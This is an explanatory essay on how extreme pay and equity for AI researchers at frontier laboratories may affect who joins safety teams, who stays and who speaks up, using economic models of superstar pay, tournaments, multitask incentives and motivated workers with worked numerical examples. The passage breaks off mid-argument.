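# How extreme pay for AI researchers affects the staffing and independence of safety teams

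## How AI researchers are paid and what safety teams do

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. Many of their researchers do capability research, which aims to make models more powerful or cheaper to train. Others belong to safety teams, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce dangers from the company's own models. Since 2025 the laboratories have competed for a few researchers by offering sums that once went only to founders and star athletes, and much of that pay comes as shares in the employer. A safety researcher paid this way owns part of the company whose models they are supposed to scrutinize, but the shares may also make them rich enough to quit.

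### What a pay package contains

A researcher's pay has three parts: a monthly salary, bonuses and equity. Bonuses are extra cash, paid either once on signing or each year for performance. Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to them, and usually takes one of two forms. A restricted stock unit is a promise of one share at a later date. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, normally the share's value on the day of the grant, so the holder gains only the increase in the share's value since then.

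Employees' equity vests, meaning that it becomes theirs on a schedule, commonly over four years. Employees who resign or are fired normally lose any equity that has not yet vested.

A hypothetical researcher joins a private laboratory on a salary of $400,000, with a yearly bonus of $60,000 and a grant of 48,000 restricted stock units that vest over four years. At $50 a share, the grant is worth $2.4 million on paper, or $600,000 a year. Her vesting cliff, the first date on which any equity vests, comes after twelve months. She receives 12,000 shares on that day, but would receive none if she left a week earlier. After the cliff, another 1,000 shares vest every month.

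After two years, the share price has tripled to $150. A private company's shares have no public market, so the employer usually decides when and how much staff may sell. Her employer arranges a sale to outside investors and lets staff sell a fifth of their vested shares. She sells 4,800 of her 24,000 shares for $720,000 before tax. Six months later, with the price unchanged, she resigns. By then 30,000 units have vested, and the 25,200 shares she still holds are worth $3.78 million, but she cannot sell them until the company arranges another sale or lists on a stock exchange. The 18,000 unvested units, which were worth $900,000 when she signed and $2.7 million when she left, go back to the company.

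| Months since joining | Share price | Units vested | Units unvested | Lost by leaving that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $50 | 0 | 48,000 | $2.4 million |
| 12 | $50 | 12,000 | 36,000 | $1.8 million |
| 24 | $150 | 24,000 | 24,000 | $3.6 million |
| 30 | $150 | 30,000 | 18,000 | $2.7 million |

The cost of leaving can rise even as a grant vests. It was twice as high after two years as just after the cliff, because the company had done well. Many employers also make new grants before the old ones run out, so that valued employees always have some unvested equity to lose.

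A rival that wants to hire this researcher has to make up for the $2.7 million in unvested equity lost by changing jobs. It does so with a buy-out award of money or shares. An award in shares usually has its own vesting schedule, which ties the researcher to the new employer. Only employers that can afford buy-out awards offer them, so someone who leaves a laboratory for a competitor may lose nothing, while someone who leaves for a university or a regulator, or to criticise the company, will probably lose all of the unvested equity.

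### The offers of 2025

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited for it in person, partly at his own homes. The New York Times reported that he had offered staff at OpenAI and Google pay packages of between $1 million and $100 million. The best-known offer went to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had dropped out of a doctorate and co-founded a start-up. Deitke declined a reported $125 million. Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer to a reported $250 million over four years, which Deitke accepted.

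The amounts researchers are offered, sign for and receive can differ. The range of $1 million to $100 million describes offers, some of which people turned down. Deitke signed, but his contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sum was in shares or what conditions came with it. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left in September 2026, after one year. On any ordinary vesting schedule, the researcher would have left before receiving most of that package.

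Very few people had this kind of bargaining power. Zuckerberg named eleven recruits in his memo announcing the division, an organisation of about 3,000 people. Meta cut 600 jobs there in October 2025.

In response, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI began courting researchers themselves. Researchers have kept moving between companies since. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* listed Noam Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI, the Nobel laureate John Jumper's move from Google to Anthropic, and the quick departures of several of Meta's expensive recruits, some of them to OpenAI. Researchers gave Axios reasons besides money, including access to computing power and a say in what gets built. Some wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock-market listing. Others feared that AI would soon do more of their work and that their pay would fall. The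 steep rise in pay has to do with the scale of the operations one researcher can affect and with how few employers are bidding.

### Ordinary pay, and Anthropic's share sale

The best figures for a typical employee come from Anthropic, because it had to disclose its finances before listing. Kabir reports employee compensation expenses of $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, based on the company's updated prospectus. That comes to $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Spending was similar earlier in the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half, about $1.6 billion a quarter. The average covers salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and a few very large packages can raise it. Still, Deitke's reported $62.5 million a year is almost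 fifty times as much. OpenAI's listing was still a prospect when Axios wrote, and without a prospectus there is no equally firm average for its staff.

A company's compensation expense also understates what early staff gained, because accounting rules generally value an equity award on the date it is granted and leave out later growth in the share price. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites the company's filing, which listed about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91 and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, an average option was worth about $80 before tax.

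Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts total employee equity at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million each. If that is right, the median employee holds about $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. Cameron's source counts 600 early employees with more than $100 million each, while Fore counts at least 400. The totals do not show how much of the equity has vested, which would be the most useful figure for judging who can afford to leave.

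Staff could not sell all their shares at once because existing holders had signed lock-up agreements, promises not to sell for a set time after the listing. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, and a further 35% after the company published its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that, under the same terms, non-founder directors and officers, current and former employees, and consultants could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further releases come roughly every two weeks after each earnings report until no restrictions remain. An employee with $10 million in vested shares could therefore sell $1 million worth immediately but would have to wait until 2027 to sell most of the rest.

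In the meantime, the shares' value changes. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 that day and $88.30 the next. Someone holding 100,000 shares would have lost $2.3 million on paper over those two days.

The listing still changed how staff can sell their shares. Some had already sold privately, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* noted, but now there is a public price, and once the lock-up ends, employees no longer have to wait for the company to arrange a buyer. But staff have to follow insider trading rules, which forbid trading a company's shares based on important information that the public lacks. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* carried a report that the company had considered making rank-and-file employees sell only through plans fixed in advance, a common way to comply with those rules. The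 rules could affect safety staff more than most, because a researcher who has just found a serious, undisclosed flaw in a model may be legally barred from selling that week.

### What safety teams do

Some safety staff test a new model before its release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a pathogen. Others attack the model's safeguards to see whether a user could get round them. Alignment researchers try to train a model to do what its developers intend, and look for cases in which it deceives them. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out what produces a given answer. Engineers build the filters and monitors that run alongside a released product. Staff also write up this work for the executives who decide whether to release the model.

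Much of safety teams' work is hard to tell apart from capability research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom had safety in mind, showed that people could train a system by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. Five years later OpenAI used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The method made the model less likely to produce abusive text and also helped turn it into a product that people wanted. Testing overlaps with capability research too. To learn whether a model can hack a network, a safety team must get the best possible performance out of it by using good tools and many attempts, much as a colleague building a coding product does.

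Safety research and work on making models more capable draw on the same skills, such as training large models, running experiments across thousands of chips, and working out why a result looks odd. Lilian Weng has done both kinds of work. She led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and Axios reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. A laboratory that paid such people much less for safety work could expect to lose them to its capabilities teams, though data is needed to show how the two groups' pay compares. Other safety staff, such as biologists who assess pathogen risks and policy specialists, have no obvious second career in capabilities work.

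### Independence, and where pay might affect it

Independence here means that safety staff can reach and report unwelcome findings without their employer's interest changing what they conclude or say. That interest can lead a tester to keep quiet about a model she believes is dangerous. It may also affect her judgment, so that a week before launch she sincerely interprets an ambiguous result as harmless. This effect on judgment is hard for anyone to detect, including the tester herself.

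Pay could act on safety teams at three points: who joins them, who stays and who speaks.

High pay attracts able people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but also people who care mostly about the money. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about recruits who come for the pay and not the mission. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. Candidates can guess which answer the company wants, so the question may not reveal their motives.

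Unvested equity gives people a reason to stay. Once it has vested and they can sell it, leaving becomes easier, though perhaps less so than one would think. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even clients with a great deal of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed. That is one adviser's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that a millionaire feels secure.

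Speaking covers disagreement inside the company, warnings to outsiders and criticism after leaving. Just before she resigned, the invented researcher held 43,200 shares and units worth $150 each. If a report of hers delayed a product and the price fell by 10%, she would lose $648,000, more than her annual salary and bonus of $460,000. One test result will rarely move a share price that far, and the larger risk may be dismissal, because she would lose the unvested part of her holding. But she also has $720,000 in savings and knows that rivals would hire her, which gives her more security than an employee without savings or offers.

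Anthropic's staff also have a formal say in company decisions. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for Class E shares, which give employees other than the founders votes on certain limited matters but have no monetary value. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and generally elect most of the board. Employees can use that power only as a group and together with the founders, so it offers little help to a single researcher with an unwelcome test result.

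## Economic models of extreme pay and competition between employers

Matt Deitke's reported package was almost fifty times the average pay at Anthropic. An employer can make such an offer without believing that the recruit is fifty times as able as anyone else. Economists have several models of how competition produces pay differences far larger than differences in talent, most of them written to explain the pay of chief executives, entertainers or bankers. They differ on what high pay rewards, and safety work does well under some of these explanations and badly under others.

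### Small differences in talent, large operations

Sherwin Rosen described the superstar effect in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). Small differences in talent can produce very large differences in pay when one person's work affects a very large operation. Buyers do not consider several mediocre performances a substitute for one excellent one, so they will pay extra for someone slightly better. A singer puts the same effort into an album whether a thousand people buy it or ten million, so recording and broadcasting let the slightly better singer serve an enormous market and make most of the sales.

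A method for training AI models is like an album in this respect. If a researcher finds a way to cut training costs by 1%, the idea saves $1 million for a company with a training budget of $100 million, and $100 million for a company with a budget of $10 billion.

The saving sets the most an employer should pay, but what the researcher gets depends on who else is bidding. Suppose one laboratory spends $10 billion a year on training and another spends $4 billion, and each needs one lead researcher. Ana would save 1% of her employer's training budget and Ben would save 0.9%. The difference is worth $10 million a year to the larger laboratory and $4 million to the smaller one, so the larger one hires Ana. It has to pay her at least $4 million more than Ben gets, or the smaller laboratory would outbid it. It will not pay her more than $10 million extra, because above that it would do better to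 hire Ben. If the smaller laboratory's budget also grew to $10 billion, Ana's premium would rise to the full $10 million, even though neither she nor her employer had changed. Two large bidders are enough to produce this result, as long as they have no agreement against hiring each other's staff.

The example assumes that a laboratory has to give the job to one person. In the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) explains that pay need not be proportional to skill when many workers together cannot do the work of one better worker. This seems true of the person who decides a model's design, but less true of experiments that a laboratory can divide among fifty people. Another problem is that a researcher's method, unlike a singer's voice, can be copied. Her colleagues can use it once they have seen it and take it to other companies, so her employer may be buying a head start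 of only a few months.

Economists also disagree about how much talent has to do with stardom. In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2012) argues that superstars can appear in markets without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may then fail to produce large differences in earnings. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) recounts a longer-running dispute with Rosen, in which Adler holds that stars need not be more talented than others because audiences like artists whom other people already know and talk about. A laboratory may likewise pursue a researcher because investors and other recruits recognize the name. One way to test these explanations is to look at what happens when a star leaves. The old employer's models should fall behind if Rosen is right, while the damage should be mostly to its recruiting if Adler is.

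Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), turned the superstar effect into an equation for the pay of chief executives:

w(n) = D(r) × S(r)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

- n is a rank. The most talented manager, number 1, runs the largest company, also number 1, because talent is worth most there.
- w(n) is the pay of manager n, and S(n) is the size of that manager's company, measured by its market value including debt.
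- r is the rank of a reference company, which Gabaix and Landier set at 250, and S(r) is its size.
- α is the rate at which company size falls with rank.
- γ is the rate at which a manager's effect grows with company size. When γ is 1, a given manager would raise the value of any company by the same percentage.
- β describes the spacing of talent. When β is 1, each step down in rank loses the same amount of talent. When it is lower, the steps are largest at the very top.
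- D(r) is a constant. It is larger when talent has more effect on a company's value, or when talent drops more steeply around rank r.

Gabaix and Landier use American data to estimate that α and γ are about 1 and β is about two-thirds. With these values, a chief executive's pay rises with the cube root of their own company's size and the two-thirds power of the reference company's size. If one company grows eightfold while the others stay the same, its chief executive's pay doubles, but if all large companies grow eightfold, pay rises eightfold at all of them because they all bid more for the same people. Gabaix and Landier attribute the sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 to a sixfold rise in the value of large companies.

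The differences in talent behind this are tiny. If the 250th-largest company could replace its chief executive with the best in the economy for a year at no extra salary, its value would rise by 0.016%, or $4 million for a company worth $25 billion. Yet the best chief executive earns 530% more than the 250th. By similar arithmetic, a company worth $1 trillion could justify a $250 million package if it expected the recruit to raise its value by 0.025%. Talent here means the market's estimate of ability, based on noisy signals such as past performance, and Gabaix and Landier think the true differences are larger.

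A generous employer can also raise pay everywhere. If a tenth of companies want to pay twice as much as others of their size, everyone's pay doubles, but if a tenth want to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%. The effect is lopsided because pay rises slowly with company size, so a company that wants to pay double has to bid as if it were more than eight times as large. Meta's 2025 offers may have worked this way. If one employer in five wants to pay double, the same formula gives a more than fourfold rise for everyone. But the formula assumes a market of many companies, so for a handful of laboratories it can at best indicate the direction of the effect.

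Stock-based pay could have a similar effect. If all boards thought that options cost them half of what they really do, chief executives' pay would double, and even a board that knew the true cost would have to pay its chief executive twice as much to keep them.

The model fits some periods and places badly. American executives' pay barely changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese pay did not keep up with the rise in company values in the 1980s. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies in those settings may have promoted their own people instead of poaching. AI laboratories poach constantly, so they are better candidates for the model. It is less clear that anyone can rank researchers. The model adds up each executive's contribution separately, while a training run depends on hundreds of people whose work is hard to disentangle. The size of operations would be a poor explanation for pay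 if laboratories with very different budgets paid equally regarded researchers about the same, or if top pay did not change after every large budget had shrunk.

### What safety work is worth to the employer

Some safety work, like capability research, is worth more at a larger company. Suppose a laboratory will not release a model until its safeguards stop users from getting instructions for making a pathogen, and the model would earn $50 million a week. An engineer's work that gets the safeguards ready two weeks sooner would be worth $100 million to the company, as much as a researcher's work that saves 1% of a $10 billion training budget. At a start-up whose model would earn $500,000 a week, the same safety work would be worth $1 million.

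Other safety work mostly benefits people outside the company. Suppose a researcher lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is again $100 million. But if the company would bear only 2% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the work is worth $2 million to it.

A finding can even have negative value for the employer. Suppose a tester discovers a flaw, and fixing it delays the launch by two weeks at a cost of $100 million. The fix prevents $300 million of expected harm, of which the company would have borne $6 million. Society gains $200 million on net, but the company loses $94 million, so an employer who cared only about profit would prefer that the tester had found nothing. Owners can care about more than profit, and courts or insurers can make a company bear more of the damage. Unless at least one of these applies,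 the superstar effect raises pay for safety staff who help a product ship but does little for those who might stop it.

Pay should therefore vary widely within safety teams. Gabaix and Landier extend their model to executives below the chief, and under their estimates an executive with an eighth of the chief's effect on the company's value earns half as much as the chief. If that carried over to research, a safety lead with an eighth of a capability lead's effect on profit would also earn half as much. A laboratory would struggle to maintain this gap for safety researchers who could move to capability research, but not for the safety team's biologists, who could not move as easily. When top pay for capability research rises, the team is likely to lose the people with the most transferable skills first, even if its budget and headcount stay the same.

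If laboratories pay the biologists about as much as they pay safety researchers whom the capabilities teams want to hire, then outside bids do not determine safety pay. Company-wide pay scales or a concern for reputation would explain safety pay better.

### Pay by rank

In a tournament, pay depends on rank against colleagues or rivals, not on absolute output. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, use this idea to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not suddenly triple. The president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone who might still win it.

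Their simplest case has two workers. Each chooses an amount of effort, μ (in the paper, investment in skill), and produces that amount plus or minus some luck, ε. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other W₂. Effort costs C(μ), and each additional unit costs more than the last.

Worker 1 wins if her lead in effort is greater than worker 2's lead in luck, that is, if μ₁ − μ₂ is greater than ε₂ − ε₁. Call the probability of this G(μ₁ − μ₂). Her expected payoff is

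G(μ₁ − μ₂) × W₁ + [1 − G(μ₁ − μ₂)] × W₂ − C(μ₁).

A little more effort raises her chance of winning at a rate g(μ₁ − μ₂), the slope of G. Winning instead of losing is worth W₁ − W₂. She keeps adding effort until the cost of one more unit, C′(μ₁), equals what that unit adds to her expected winnings:

C′(μ₁) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(μ₁ − μ₂).

Worker 2 has the same costs and reasons the same way, so both choose the same effort, the difference between them is zero, and

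C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Adding $1 million to both would attract more applicants but would not make anyone work harder.

Suppose that working μ extra hours per week for a year costs a worker $500 × μ², so the next weekly hour costs about $1,000 × μ. Suppose also that between equal workers, one more weekly hour raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, so g(0) is 0.02. A prize gap of $500,000 then makes each of them work 10 extra hours per week, and a gap of $1 million makes them work 20. Each still wins half the time. If each extra weekly hour is worth $10,000 to the employer over the year, 10 hours bring in $100,000 per worker and cost the worker $50,000 in time and strain. Twenty hours bring in $200,000 and cost $200,000, leaving no net gain. Lazear and Rosen argue that competition limits this, because a rival with a smaller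 gap could hire both workers away.

Paying by rank makes sense when an employer can tell who did better more easily than it can measure what each person produced. Green and Stokey's *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that it also helps when luck strongly affects everyone at once, and that individual contracts work better without this shared luck. Capability research fits both conditions fairly well. New chips can improve every team's results in the same month, and comparing teams cancels that out. Safety testers are harder to rank. If one finds four serious flaws and another finds none, the second may have been careless or had a safer model to test.

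The tournament model fits equity pay less well. In Lazear and Rosen's model, employers fix the prizes in advance, whereas the value of shares depends on how the company does, and one researcher's success makes colleagues richer too. Shared ownership should make researchers compete less with colleagues and more with other laboratories. If top pay follows outside offers more closely than promotions or internal rankings, the internal tournament explains little of it. Meta's 2025 offers suggest this is the case, since they went to people who had not won any contest at Meta.

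In the race between companies, risk matters as well as effort. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, lets contestants choose how much luck to add to their results, and finds that they take too much risk and make too little effort. When luck counts for more, the term g(0) falls, so an extra hour of work does less for anyone's chances. If both workers in the example take gambles that lower g(0) from 0.02 to 0.005, a $1 million gap leads them to work 5 extra hours instead of 20, and each still wins half the time. Both workers are better off, and the employer is worse off. As a remedy, Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the most moderate result.

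Overconfidence can reverse the effect. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) models contestants who each wrongly think they are the favourite. They expect that luck would reduce their chance of winning, so they may take fewer risks than rational players would. Laboratory leaders who are sure they are ahead might likewise be more careful than leaders who think the race is even.

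A laboratory can take risks by cutting tests short or trying an unproven design. If second place and last place paid the same, a company that was going to lose anyway would gain nothing from work that makes disasters rarer. AI companies are not quite in that position, because several can earn large sums at once and one of them could lose far more than its rank in a serious accident. Evidence that laboratories with close rivals test their models for as long as those without would count against applying Hvide's result to them.

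### Duties that nobody measures

Employers can measure some parts of a job much better than others. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use this difference to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who would respond to bonuses. They argue that people have limited attention to divide between tasks, so a bonus for work the employer can measure draws attention away from work it can't. If the unmeasured work is important enough, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

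Bénabou and Tirole (2015), in *Bonus Culture*, build on this idea. Their worker puts effort b into a measured task, such as sales, and effort a into an unmeasured one, such as teamwork or long-term investment. At a laboratory, b might be raising a model's test scores and a might be following up an odd result that nobody else has noticed. The worker's measured output is θ + b, where θ is talent. She receives y for each unit of it, plus a fixed sum z. Nobody pays her for a, but she gets satisfaction v from each unit. Her utility is

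va + (θ + b)y + z − cost(a, b),

and effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring.

The table shows the effect of a bonus when v = 1, the cost is a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2, and each unit of either task is worth 2 to the employer. The worker then chooses a = (4 − 2y)/3 and b = (4y − 2)/3. The last column gives the combined gain of worker and employer, excluding the part that depends only on talent.

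| Bonus rate (y) | Unmeasured effort (a) | Measured effort (b) | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |

The best rate is 1. At a rate of 2, the worker gets the full value of all the work the employer can measure, and she stops doing the work it can't measure.

Competition for talent can push employers above the best bonus rate. Bénabou and Tirole assume that only the workers know how talented they are. A high bonus with a low fixed sum appeals most to talented people because they produce more. Employers competing for them raise the bonus until less talented applicants prefer the ordinary contract. In the example, if talented workers produce a third of a unit more than others, their bonus rate rises to 1.5 and their unmeasured effort falls by half. If they produce one and a half units more, the rate rises to 1.75 and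 unmeasured effort falls by three-quarters.

An employer without rivals, by contrast, keeps bonuses for less talented workers too low because it worries about overpaying the talented ones. Welfare is highest at an intermediate level of competition. Past that point, more competition lowers profits, widens the gap between workers and takes more effort away from the unmeasured task.

Bénabou and Tirole quote an account of investment banks that were losing staff to hedge funds. Between 1998 and 2006, the major banks' trading for their own profit grew from under 20% of their revenues to 45%. This growth fits Bénabou and Tirole's model, but the banks had also seen how profitable the hedge funds were, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from competition for staff. *The Good Banker* also draws on their model to explain how a destructive bonus culture can develop inside banks.

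Parts of the model fit AI laboratories, where a better test score or a cheaper training run shows up within weeks, but the value of a warning may become clear only if someone ignores it. Imperfect measures of safety work would not fully solve the problem. In a version of the model where employers can measure both tasks with some error, competition raises both bonuses too far, and the less accurately one task is measured, the more the excess falls on the other.

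It is less clear that laboratories pay the kind of bonus that causes this harm. In the model, the harm comes from y, the reward for measured output, while a large fixed sum z does not distort effort. A $250 million grant that vests as long as the researcher stays is mostly z. Its value also depends on the share price, which an ordinary employee can hardly affect. A star researcher might affect it, so for that person shares are closer to a bonus. For everyone else, the model applies if the company bases the next grant on test scores and launch dates, even if nobody calls the grant a bonus. The model does not describe the laboratories that compete hardest for staff if they give these measures little weight in new grants, or if their researchers follow up odd results as often as before.

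Bénabou and Tirole also assume that every worker has the same v, but AI researchers differ in how much they care about safety. In the example, someone with a v of 1.5 who receives the inflated bonus rate of 1.5 chooses an unmeasured effort of 1, which is more than the ordinary worker provides at the best rate. Hiring people who care about the work can therefore make up for a bad bonus scheme, as long as the same pay does not attract people who care less.

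In the simplest version of the model, a legal cap on bonuses, set at the best rate, solves the problem. But employers may then compete with other rewards, such as freedom to do outside consulting or easier terms for quitting, which can be more wasteful than bonuses. AI laboratories could offer computing power, which researchers already give as a reason for changing employers. Bénabou and Tirole find that a small tax on total pay always helps, but a confiscatory one does harm.

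### Competition for staff and risk in banks

Two models of banking treat competition for staff as a source of risk in itself. John Thanassoulis, in "The Case for Intervening in Bankers' Pay" (2012), starts from the advantage that bonuses, unlike salaries, shrink when a bank has a bad year. The same logic would hold for a laboratory that has $6 billion left after other costs in a good year and $2 billion in a bad one. If it owes $3 billion in salaries, it loses $1 billion in the bad year. If it instead pays staff half of what is left, they get $3 billion in the good year and $1 billion in the bad one, and the laboratory makes no loss in either. Bénabou and Tirole blame variable pay for distorting effort, whereas Thanassoulis treats it as protection against losses.

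Thanassoulis argues that the level of bankers' pay makes banks more likely to fail. When one bank bids for another's staff, the other bank has to pay more to keep them, even if the bid is unsuccessful. That leaves it with less money to absorb losses, and the bidder has no incentive to consider this. Thanassoulis recommends limiting the share of a bank's balance sheet that goes on bonuses, but warns that very strict caps would backfire.

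Laboratories do raise each other's pay bills in this way. But shares protect a company even better than bonuses do, because they use no cash and the cost falls mainly on the other shareholders, whose stakes shrink. If a laboratory spends several times as much on computing as on staff, a bidding war over researchers is unlikely to ruin it. The model would matter more for a smaller company that had to match a much larger one's offers in cash. Such a company might cut safety testing to pay for them. If testing budgets at such companies stayed stable after a round of poaching, that would be evidence against this.

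"Seeking Alpha" (Viral Acharya, Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin, 2016) examines how competition for managers affects what they do, rather than what they cost. Employers learn how good a manager is by watching projects play out. If managers cannot easily move, a company can use what it earns from the strong ones to keep paying the weak ones. If they can move, the strong ones leave for employers that pay them their full worth, and the company can no longer afford to protect the rest. Managers who dislike the risk of being found weak therefore have a reason to delay the discovery. They may change jobs before their projects finish, or choose projects whose risks take years to appear.

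Some of Meta's expensive recruits left so quickly that outsiders could hardly have judged their work, which fits this model. The moves of Noam Shazeer and John Jumper fit it badly, because both already had long public records and so had little to gain from delaying a verdict on their ability. A simple contest between large bidders explains those moves better. Vesting also delays departures, unless a new employer offers a buy-out award. Following the projects that researchers leave behind would be a good test of the model. If those projects do no worse than the ones whose leaders stayed, researchers are unlikely to be leaving to avoid being judged. If they do worse, safety staff have a particular problem, because a thorough early test can expose a weak project while its leader is still there to take the blame.

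## Economic models of who takes, keeps and risks a safety job

The superstar and tournament models explain what employers are willing to pay, but researchers choosing between jobs also care about what the work is for. Employers have to pay more for jobs that people dislike and can pay less for jobs that people want. Economists call these pay differences compensating differentials. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) quotes Adam Smith's 1776 explanation of the "exorbitant rewards" of opera singers, whose profession the public then looked down on. Smith expected their pay to fall if opinion changed, because more people would apply.

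The Cornell economist Robert Frank applied the idea to moral satisfaction in "What Price the Moral High Ground?" (1996). Cassar and Meier (2018) summarize some of his evidence in *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*. Cornell undergraduates said they would take a 50% pay cut to write advertisements for the American Cancer Society instead of Camel cigarettes. Expert witnesses testified for cigarette regulation as volunteers, while the tobacco industry had to pay its witnesses heavily. Frank also studied the salaries of recent Cornell graduates, but Benedict, McClough and McClough (2006) object in *The price of morals* that people so new to work have had little time to weigh pay against moral satisfaction.

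A motivated worker is someone who will accept lower pay for a job whose purpose they value, and the mission discount is the pay they give up. Frank argues in *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy* that companies that can credibly offer such work have a powerful recruiting advantage. A safety team could give its company this advantage in hiring for other teams too. If 2,000 employees each accept $50,000 a year less because they think their company takes safety seriously, the company saves $100 million a year. This saving gives the company a good reason to fund a safety team, but also a reason to fear public criticism from the team, which could make other employees reconsider whether the company takes safety seriously.

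Evidence that people accept lower pay for mission-driven work is easier to find in surveys than in actual wages. *Pay Beliefs and the Amenity-Pay Tradeoff* (Andresen, Bhuller and Løvgren, 2026) suggests that this is partly because job seekers misjudge what jobs pay. In its survey of about 1,000 students in Oslo, respondents would have given up 23% of their pay for a permanent contract, but they also expected permanent jobs to pay 8.5% more than otherwise identical temporary ones. The actual difference was 2.2%. People who expect the job they prefer to pay more don't think they are giving up pay by taking it.

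A very productive employer can offer both better pay and better conditions. A frontier laboratory, for example, may offer a safety researcher more money and a stronger sense of purpose than a university does. In that case, the mission discount, meaning the pay people give up to do work they believe in, appears only when safety jobs are compared with capability research.

### Motivated workers and rival offers

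Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), model an employer who hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. The worker then gets a bonus b, plus a personal satisfaction θ from having served the mission. The worker does best by choosing

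e = b + θ.

A dollar of mission value therefore produces as much effort as a dollar of bonus, and it costs the employer nothing. If the worker has no good alternative, the employer offers a bonus of (π − θ)/2, or no bonus at all if the worker cares about success more than the employer does. If the worker has an alternative worth u, the employer may have to pay more. With no fixed wage, the bonus that just persuades the worker to join is

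b = √(2u) − θ.

The calculations for the table use millions of dollars, and the results are converted back to dollars. Success is worth $600,000 to the employer and $200,000 to the motivated worker. The value of a rival offer is calculated after subtracting the effort the rival job takes.

| Worker and rival offer | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated, no good offer | $300,000 | 30% | $90,000 |
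| Motivated, no good offer | $200,000 | 40% | $160,000 |
| Motivated, offer worth $180,000 | $400,000 | 60% | $120,000 |
| Motivated, offer worth $320,000 | $600,000 | 80% | $0 |

When a boom elsewhere improves the rival offer, the motivated worker still accepts $200,000 less than an unmotivated one would, but the bonus has to rise. In the last row, the bonus equals the employer's entire gain from success, so a better rival offer would end the job. Besley and Ghatak point to American nonprofit hospitals, which tied managers' pay more closely to economic results as competition in health care increased.

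Effort rises in the lower rows because the employer pays a bonus for success. This is less relevant to safety work, because success in safety testing is hard to measure. An employer that cannot reward good testing directly has to rely more on θ.

### Who accepts a safety job

Besley and Ghatak assume that all workers are equally able, so their model leaves open what pay does to skill. A simpler version, without effort or bonuses, makes it easier to add skill. A researcher with offers of both kinds takes the safety job if

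safety pay + mission value ≥ capability pay.

A researcher's mission value is the extra yearly pay that would just make up for doing capability research instead of safety work. Suppose that mission values are spread evenly from $0 to $1 million a year. If capability research pays $300,000 a year more than safety work, the 70% of researchers with mission values of at least $300,000 accept the safety job. With a gap of $600,000, 40% accept it, and with a gap above $1 million, nobody does.

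The even spread is a simplifying assumption. Some researchers believe that better AI will cure diseases and would want extra pay to leave capability research, so their mission value is negative. Others might take the capability job and give the extra $300,000 to a safety charity. Besley and Ghatak doubt that donating is as good as doing the work, because donors cannot be sure how an organisation will use their money and many people want to take part themselves.

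Skill matters because the best researchers get the largest rival offers. Suppose 100 ordinary researchers could each earn $1 million a year in capability research, and 100 top researchers could each earn $1.5 million. Both groups have the same spread of mission values, and the laboratory pays all its safety staff the same.

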